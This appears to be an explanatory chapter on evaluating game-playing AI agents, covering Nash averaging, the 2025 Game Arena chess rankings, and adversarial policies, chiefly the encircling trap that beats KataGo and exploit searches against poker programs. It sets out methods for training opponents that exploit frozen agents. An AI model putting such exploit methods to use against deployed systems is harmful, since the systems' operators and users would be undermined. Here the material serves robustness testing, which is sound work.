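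*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) argues that Nash averaging may judge agents on just a few tasks when plenty of other results are available. It also doesn't let an organiser give more weight to tasks that matter more. This is a problem when repetition is meaningful. If two thirds of real players use one opening, an agent's average across the population should depend heavily on how it handles that opening, but Nash averaging would treat those players as copies of one player. An alternative borrowed from elections treats each task as a voter. In the example in *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026), 57 Atari games each contribute one ranking of the agents, so an enormous score in one game can't outweigh all the others.

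An organiser can still use Nash averaging to choose opponents, even if the final report uses a simple average. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) describes using it to pick test opponents for agents that play simulated football. The researchers started with ten teams trained by different methods, and Nash averaging gave weight to only three. Those three had varied styles and non-transitive results, so they made a more demanding test than the three teams with the highest Elo ratings might have. But Nash averaging can only give weight to teams on the original list, so it can miss a strong opponent that was left off.

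### Skill and style as a spinning top

Czarnecki and colleagues give a reason to expect fewer circles (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) among very strong players. They picture a game as a spinning top, in which height is skill and width is the variety of styles that beat one another in circles. The shape is narrow at the bottom because there are few ways to lose to everybody. It is wide in the middle, where many styles counter each other, and narrows again near perfect play because few styles still work.

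To test this, they generated about 1,000 programs for each of several games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a 3 × 3 board. They varied the programs' search depth and random choices, and included some programs that tried to lose. They found the mixture of programs that no program could beat on average, set those programs aside as the top layer, and repeated the process with the rest. The layers were largest at middling levels of skill. They found a similar pattern among AlphaStar's agents, but not in some games designed for studying theory rather than for people to enjoy.

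*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same pattern in human games from two online chess sites, and *JiangJun* (2023) found it in over 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. In the chess data, no layer contained many more than 50 strategies. So fifty well-chosen opponents might represent the styles at one level better than thousands of similar ones, but an organiser would first have to identify those fifty.

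An agent can beat every human and still be far from perfect play. Unless we know how close it is, this is a weaker argument for testing a top agent against only a few strong opponents. Czarnecki and colleagues also warn that training can produce agents that meet their training goal but are highly exploitable, and suggest that circles may therefore cause more trouble for AI than for people. An opponent that does well against one agent may also be bad at the game in general, like the program that beat the strong Go AI KataGo but lost to amateurs.

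No field of opponents could include every circle of strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a circle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In their construction, each player encodes its identity in its early stones, which it places on its own half of the board. Each then reads the other's code and deliberately wins or loses according to a table agreed in advance. Nobody would normally play like this, and the proof doesn't establish the spinning-top shape, but it does show that a game can have a huge number of different strategies without any of them being strong.

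### A knockout and a full ranking in the same competition

In August 2025, Google DeepMind and the data science site Kaggle launched Game Arena, where AI models compete at games. It began with a three-day chess exhibition for eight language models. The exhibition was a knockout with best-of-four matches, and the models could not use tools such as chess engines (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The organisers seeded the models using preliminary test matches (*Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?*, 2025).

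Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* said that the final ranking would come from a separate all-play-all competition rather than the knockout, with more than a hundred matches between every pair of models. Kaggle's published results gave the number as more than 40 per pair. Chessdom covers the knockout in *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess* and gives the leading ratings from the larger competition in *AI models chess rating list published* (2025).

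| | Knockout exhibition | All-play-all ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Pairings among the eight models | 8 of 28 | All 28 |
| Games per pairing | 4 | More than 40 |
| Total games | 32 | More than 1,100 |
| OpenAI's o3 | First, after three 4–0 wins | First, with an estimated human rating of 1686 |
| xAI's Grok 4 | Second, after losing the final 0–4 | Second, with 1395 |

Both formats placed o3 first and Grok 4 second, but the ranking supports a much stronger claim about the gap between them. A 4–0 final gives a lower bound of only 47% on the winner's true win rate, so it can't rule out an even match. The ratings imply that o3 would score about 84% against Grok 4. If we ignore draws, a model that strong would win four games in a row about half the time, so the result of the final was unsurprising and not very informative.

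A knockout also gives little information about how the players other than the winner rank. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat o4-mini 3.5 to 0.5 in the match for third place, according to *OpenAI's o3 Crushes Grok 4 In Final*, but the format did not rank the four models that lost in the first round. One of them, Kimi K2, lost to o3, the eventual winner, so it could have been the second-best model and still have finished level with the worst. If the results had been non-transitive, a different draw might have produced a different champion.

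o3 finished first in both formats, but only against other language models. Its rating of 1686 is that of a decent amateur, while the Top Chess Engine Championship requires an estimated 3000. By the Elo formula, taken literally, o3 would score less than one point in 1,900 games against an engine rated 3000. Google said at the launch that specialised engines would beat every model in the competition. The eight models were also less varied than their number suggests, since two were from Google and two from OpenAI.

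### Broader rankings in 2026

Game Arena still combines live shows with larger rankings. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, announced that it was adding poker and Werewolf, a game where players try to identify hidden traitors through conversation. Professional players commented on three days of broadcasts, while the full rankings were based on many more games. By then Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led both the chess and Werewolf rankings. The earlier leaders' results were therefore out of date within six months, which is a reason to include a date and a list of entrants with any ranking.

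When a test adds more games, those that are much quicker than the others can produce most of the results and dominate the combined score. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) presents a system for ranking language models over ten games that balances each game's influence. It also lists the skills each game tests, so an organiser can see which ones are missing. The ratings use the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts results from differences in strength, much as Elo does. Such a rating is useful for comparing general strength, but it can't represent a cycle in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A.

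Lanctot's system also saves money by scheduling more matches between models whose order is still uncertain and fewer between the rest. In practice, this cut the number of matches by 61.7%. That figure slightly misstates the saving because the system counted each match in two team games as four records, but the saving across the other eight games was 61.9%. The approach works for ranking models but is less suitable for finding blind spots, because once one model is clearly ahead of another, the system is unlikely to schedule the extra matches in which the weaker one might find a way to win.

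## Searching for an opponent that beats the AI

An organiser can search for an opponent that beats the AI by training an adversarial policy, a program that learns only to beat one particular agent. Such a program may beat a strong agent even if it loses to almost everyone else.

Freezing the agent makes this search much easier. When two players are both learning, each has to keep adjusting to the other. A frozen agent always responds to a given position with the same probabilities, so the learner can treat its moves like rolls of loaded dice. This turns the two-player game into a one-player problem, which the learner can practise for as many games as its developers can run.

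Suppose a frozen rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. With a tie worth half a point, paper scores 0.55 against it on average, rock 0.50 and scissors 0.45. A learner only has to try each move often enough to see that paper does best. It can then play paper every time, because the frozen player will never react.

An agent's exploitability is how far its worst-case score falls below what perfect play would guarantee. Any opponent that a search finds puts a lower bound on it. Suppose the players swap sides equally, so perfect play guarantees 50%. If the opponent scores 70%, the agent's worst-case score is at most 30%, and its exploitability is at least 20 percentage points. More searching may find a better opponent and raise this bound, but it can never show that the agent's exploitability is low.

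### Local best response in poker

Finding the true best response to a no-limit hold'em program would take far too much computation. Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling's method, local best response, makes a quick approximation instead. Moravčík and colleagues used it to test DeepStack and several older poker programs. The method needs to know how likely the program is to take each action with each hand, and it works as follows:

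1. Keep a list of the hands the program could hold, with a probability for each. Whenever the program acts, raise the probability of the hands with which it often acts that way and lower the others.
2. At each decision, consider a short list of actions, such as folding, calling and betting the size of the pot.
3. Calculate what each action would win on average if nobody bet again for the rest of the hand.
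4. Take the best action, and repeat at the next decision.

Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and the program folds 80% of its possible hands to a bet of 100. A player with worthless cards who bets 100 wins the pot 80% of the time and loses the bet 20% of the time, for an average gain of 60 chips.

The method assumes that nobody will bet again, which is often false, so it can miss better plays. But it doesn't exaggerate the program's weakness, because the researchers record what the method actually wins when it plays. Apart from luck, the true best response would win at least as much.

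Moravčík and colleagues tried several lists of permitted actions. In the two settings below, the method always called in the first two betting rounds and could bet in the last two. The figures are its winnings in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand.

| Program tested | Pot-sized and all-in bets only | 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
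| Always folding | 750 | 750 |
| DeepStack | −383 | −775 |

Slumbot and Act1 were within 20 mbb of each other in direct play. Moravčík and colleagues report that Act1 was 1,300 mbb less exploitable than Slumbot, but the gap depends on the search. It is 1,423 mbb with the short list of bets, 461 with the long list, and 718 when comparing the worst result for each program.

Giving the method more bet sizes to choose from did not always increase its winnings. Against Slumbot, it won less with 56 bet sizes than with two, because the action that looks best at one decision can spoil a bigger opportunity later. Staying passive in the early rounds sometimes helped for a similar reason, since it kept the hand going until the pot was large enough to make the program's later mistakes expensive.

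Local best response lost at least 383 mbb per hand to DeepStack in every setting that Moravčík and colleagues report. They wrote that this did not prove DeepStack flawless, and their results against another program, Full Cards, show why. Full Cards treated every combination of cards separately but planned for only a few bet sizes. Local best response lost 536 mbb per hand when it used only those sizes, so that test alone would have found no weakness, but it won 2,403 mbb per hand when it could choose from 56 sizes.

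### Approximate best response in Go and chess

Local best response relies on knowledge specific to poker. Timbers and colleagues developed a more general method, approximate best response, in which a learner works out for itself how to beat the agent. It adapts AlphaZero's training method:

1. Freeze the agent and give the learner neural networks that suggest moves and estimate who is winning.
2. Before each of the learner's moves, search through possible continuations. On the agent's turns, use the agent's own move probabilities.
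3. Play the game out against the agent, and train the learner's networks on the results.
4. Once the learner is winning, let the agent search further ahead, and continue training.

The second step is the main difference from ordinary self-play. A normal search evaluates each move against the opponent's best reply, so it rejects a trap that a good player would avoid. Suppose a move loses if the opponent answers correctly and wins otherwise. A normal search values the move at zero, but if the frozen agent answers correctly only 10% of the time, the move is worth 0.9 against it.

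*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that the learner won 90% of its Go games against a copy of AlphaZero that used no search, and 65% when AlphaZero examined 800 positions before each move. How impressive these wins are depends on how strong that copy was. The paper compared the 800-position version with other players in three ways, and the estimates ranged from roughly the level of the top 300 humans to slightly better than Lee Sedol.

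In chess, the same method failed to beat an agent that had trained for longer. That agent may have been much harder to exploit, or the search may have needed more training or a different starting point, so the failure does not prove that no exploit exists.

### Measuring the cost of an exploit

Exploitability is useful in poker, but it can't distinguish a strong chess program with one flaw from a program that always resigns. Chess and Go involve no luck or hidden information, so if a program always makes the same move in the same position, an opponent who can steer it into one losing mistake can beat it every time it plays that side.

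The amount of computation needed to find an exploit distinguishes these programs better. Tseng and colleagues define it as the least computation needed to train an opponent that wins a chosen share of games while using no more computation per move than the agent. They often express it as a percentage of the computation used to train the agent. For an opponent that wins half its games, this figure can never exceed 100%, because repeating the agent's own training would produce an equal player.

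The effort required also depends on access. Someone who has a copy of the agent's files can match its strength without any search by using the copy as the opponent. An attacker with no access can learn only from the agent's games. Results for different levels of access therefore need to be reported separately.

A successful attack shows that beating an agent takes no more resources than the attackers used, but someone else might need fewer. Measurements of the resources needed therefore tend to make an agent look safer than it is, as measurements of exploitability do.

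### The attack on KataGo

KataGo is a free Go program that many players use for practice and analysis. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes how Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and their colleagues trained adversarial policies against it in 2022, when it was the strongest publicly available Go program.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary had to follow these rules. During training, it could run KataGo's network on any position to see which moves KataGo was likely to make, but it could not look inside the network.

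The adversary started with random settings and learned from games against frozen versions of KataGo. The training data included only the adversary's moves, since the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. An untrained adversary would lose every game against the full program and learn very slowly, so the team started with early, weak versions. They switched to a stronger version whenever the adversary won more than half its games. Later they let KataGo search further ahead, and usually required a 75% win rate before the next step.

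### The passing attack and the scoring rules

The team's first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics card, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary secured a small corner and scattered a few stones through the much larger area KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended.

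Two human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were doomed and remove them before counting, which would give KataGo an easy win. But the match used Tromp–Taylor rules, a computer-friendly system that leaves such stones on the board. The stones stopped KataGo from scoring the territory around them, so the adversary won on the points from its corner.

The result may therefore reflect the scoring rules more than any weakness at Go. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under these rules more than any others, and that they had switched off its options for human-style scoring. Its network also gave it more than a 99.5% chance of winning just before it lost. This is good evidence that the pass was a real mistake in the game KataGo was configured to play, but much weaker evidence that the adversary beat it at Go as people play it.

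The attack also depended heavily on KataGo playing without search. When KataGo examined eight positions per move, the adversary's usual method won only 15% of games. A slower method that predicted KataGo's search more accurately won 88%, but only 8% when KataGo examined 16 positions per move.

The team then removed the disputed condition by changing KataGo so that it could not pass while it still had useful moves to make. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. The team trained a new adversary against the changed program, and it learned a way to win that did not depend on passing and also worked against the original KataGo.

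### Win rates against a searching KataGo

Go programmers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions a program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo without search plays like a weak professional, and that it passes the best humans somewhere beyond 128 visits. The new adversary used 600 visits. Its results against the original KataGo were:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
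|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 41 of 50 |
| 10 million | 36 of 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo's worst-case score is about 3% or lower, and its exploitability is at least 0.47 out of a possible 0.50. At 10 million visits, the adversary's win rate is 72%, with a one-sided 95% lower bound of about 60%, still above the 50% of an even match. KataGo needs more than an hour per move for that much search, even on high-end consumer hardware.

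The adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train. Wang and colleagues estimated this at 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, but Tseng and colleagues later raised the estimate for KataGo, which lowers the share to about 10%. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with about half as much compute, won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The final adversary learned from about a million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million, and used a far smaller network.

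The adversary was winning because it had learned a trap. Letting it read further ahead, with more than 600 visits, did not help and may have made it slightly worse.

### How the encircling trap works

In a typical game that the team's Go expert analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. The adversary's opening moves were poor. On move 20, the adversary began building a small, doomed-looking group in one quarter of the board. KataGo surrounded this group, and the surrounding stones eventually joined into a ring.

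From move 74, the adversary slowly surrounded the ring from the outside. KataGo could have saved itself by capturing some of the adversary's stones, and a person who had played for only a few months might have seen how, but KataGo kept playing elsewhere. After move 189 the ring could no longer escape, and its capture was enough to decide the game.

KataGo's network usually gave KataGo more than a 99% chance of winning for most of such a game. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that the network had learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on rings. Such rings are rare in normal games, so self-play did little to correct the error.

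The researchers tested this idea by changing a single stone to break the ring. In one position from a real game, the change affected the true score by at most one point and didn't change the best moves, but it greatly changed KataGo's assessment. This is good evidence that the ring itself caused the network's error.

More search reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. When the team gave KataGo 500,000 visits in ten positions where it had made the losing move with 1,600, it found a winning move in eight. However, adversaries trained against deeper searches learned to set traps that took longer to play out. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

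### Other programs and human players

The adversary also won a few games against Go programs it had never trained on, 8 of 132 against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat either program, and the adversary was still choosing its moves as if it were playing KataGo.

People were better at adapting the trick. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used its method without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based program that was the strongest available on the online server KGS. The one-sided lower bound on his win rate is 72%. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.

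Pelrine even won after giving JBXKata005 nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would beat almost any opponent, including the best programs. Other players have since used the trick against ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

His wins show that the exploit does not depend on an exact sequence of moves or on access to the program's network. A person can learn it from game records and use it on a program they have never studied. This makes it much more relevant to a public match, since an organiser might reasonably exclude an exploit that only a computer could carry out from a claim about human opponents.

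### Amateurs, the adversary, KataGo and professionals

The adversary is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The team also put it on KGS for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and settled at around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. The results form a circle:

| Winner | Loser | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | The adversary | The novice's wins and the KGS ranking |
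| The adversary | KataGo | 973 wins in 1,000 games at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo | Professionals | Mostly indirect: KataGo is stronger than ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 games against four top-30 professionals |

When the adversary played people, it predicted their replies as if it were playing KataGo. A better model of human players might have improved its results, although Wang and colleagues doubt the adversary would have won many more games.

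The circle also complicates the usual way of estimating KataGo's strength. Wang and colleagues estimated its Elo rating at about 4,500 with 512 visits by linking its results against other programs to those programs' results against people. The top human had 3,845, so KataGo would be expected to score about 98% against that player. This calculation doesn't allow for non-transitive results like the adversary's. The estimate is probably still reasonable for opponents who play normal Go, especially since ELF OpenGo beat professionals directly.

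### Is KataGo superhuman?

Wang et al. and Tseng et al. both call KataGo superhuman. A 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, titled *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, argues the opposite on the grounds that strong human players can beat the strongest programs.

A professional who plays normal Go against KataGo at a high search setting will almost certainly lose. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. A computer search found the trick that people now use to beat it.

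Human champions have never faced an equivalent test, because nobody can keep a champion from learning while playing a million games against them and checking their likely reply to any position. A search like that might well find traps for people too. Judging KataGo by its worst case and humans by their tournament results holds the program to a higher standard.

Critics can answer that the kind of mistake matters as well as how hard it was to find. In Tseng and colleagues' full test of human robustness, an observer who knows everything about a game chooses moments when a person of ordinary skill takes over from the program. The program fails if the person would consistently and deliberately do much better than the program. KataGo fails badly because an amateur can defend against the encircling trap almost every time.

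An organiser could run a version of this test by showing amateurs positions from just before the program's worst mistakes and asking them for a move. The organiser should mix in ordinary positions so that the amateurs can't tell from the selection that something is wrong.

Unlike a human champion, a frozen program also can't adapt after losing to the trick. The trick's origin is a weak excuse for the loss too, because people learn openings from books and from one another, and we still credit them with the games they win that way.

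Most of the disagreement over whether KataGo is superhuman comes from using the word in two senses. It can mean that KataGo beats nearly all people who play normally, including the best, which is true. It can also mean that no person can beat KataGo reliably, which was false in 2022.

### Attempts to fix the weakness

Wu began training KataGo against the trap in December 2022. He chose positions in which the trap was already under way and used them to start 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against a new version that used search. But after another 1,155 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against that version at 4,096 visits, using a variation of the same trap.

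Tseng and colleagues continued the contest and tested two further defences. The last column below compares the adversary's total training cost with the agent's.

| Defence | Agent's visits | Adversary's win rate | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Same version, different exploit | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Added positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
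| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Same agent, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The adversary used a different exploit, without a ring, against the December 2023 version. It arranged the stones so that KataGo gave away two stones, apparently for nothing. KataGo then needed to capture one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position prevented it, which saved one of the adversary's doomed groups. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network received a list of the moves that the rule forbids. A person could avoid this simply by keeping the two stones.

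For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. After nine rounds, the agent could beat all the adversaries it had trained against, usually with only a little search. But the researchers could train new adversaries that beat it, again by using rings. The rings differed in size, location and the stones inside them. People barely notice such differences, but training against one kind of ring did not reliably protect the agent against another.

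This defence probably also made the agent worse at normal Go. The original KataGo won 66% of games against the defended version when both used 4,096 visits. An organiser who accepts a more robust version of an agent should therefore repeat the ordinary games as well.

The third defence tested whether the fault lay in KataGo's type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. They estimate that it reached top human level with 32,768 visits. The original adversary, which had not been trained against this program, still won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. A retrained adversary won most of its games even when the program used far more visits.

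The 467% in the table means that training this adversary took more computation in total than training the agent it beat, so the result does not show that the new program could be exploited from scratch with little computation. Most of the adversary's total went into the original attack on KataGo, and the retraining took less computation than training the new program. The experiment mainly shows that convolutional networks are not the sole cause of the weakness. Self-play is a plausible cause, since all these programs learned by playing copies of themselves, but the experiment did not test other ways of training.

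All three defences made attacks require more computation or work less well in some conditions, and blocking a known attack took fairly little computation. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster ways of generating attacks might eventually cover enough variations. They also suggest updating the agent while people are attacking it, so that attackers would again face a changing opponent. A test of such an agent would have to include the updates.

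The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the win rates do not measure how easily someone could beat a Go program released in 2025 or 2026. An organiser using a later program should first try the published attacks against it. If those attacks fail, the organiser should retrain the old adversaries against the new program, which is how researchers got past KataGo's earlier defences.

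### What a failed search proves

A search that finds no exploit shows only that one method failed with a certain amount of computation and access. Against the agent that came out of the nine rounds, one adversary stopped improving after 1,401 GPU-days and won only 4% of games when the agent used 4,096 visits. Another adversary won 59% at the same setting. Anyone who had run only the first search could have wrongly concluded that a few thousand visits made the agent safe.

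During the rounds, three of the adversaries did poorly against the versions they had trained to beat, which made those versions look unusually robust. The final adversary then beat all three versions. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

A failed search is better evidence when the same method has worked on similar agents. Local best response won thousands of mbb per hand from several older poker programs, so its losses to DeepStack suggest that DeepStack lacks those programs' most obvious flaws. They are much weaker evidence about flaws that take several well-planned bets to exploit, because the method does not plan that far ahead.

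An organiser can test whether a search is able to find weaknesses by planting one. For example, the developers could train a copy of the agent to misplay one rare kind of position, without telling the people who run the search. If the search misses the planted weakness, then finding nothing in the real agent is only weak evidence that the agent has no weaknesses. If the search finds it quickly, the organiser has some idea of what the search can detect, though a natural flaw may be harder to find than a planted one.

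Running many searches does not produce a statistical limit on exploitability either. The rule of three works for repeated games because each game is an independent sample of the same matchup. Ten adversaries trained by one method are not a random sample of all possible opponents, and they may all miss the same weakness. A team whose search fails should therefore report its access to the agent, its method, the computation it used, the number of separate starting points and the agent's search settings. It can then say, for instance, that 1,000 GPU-days from five starting points produced no adversary that won more than 10% of its games.
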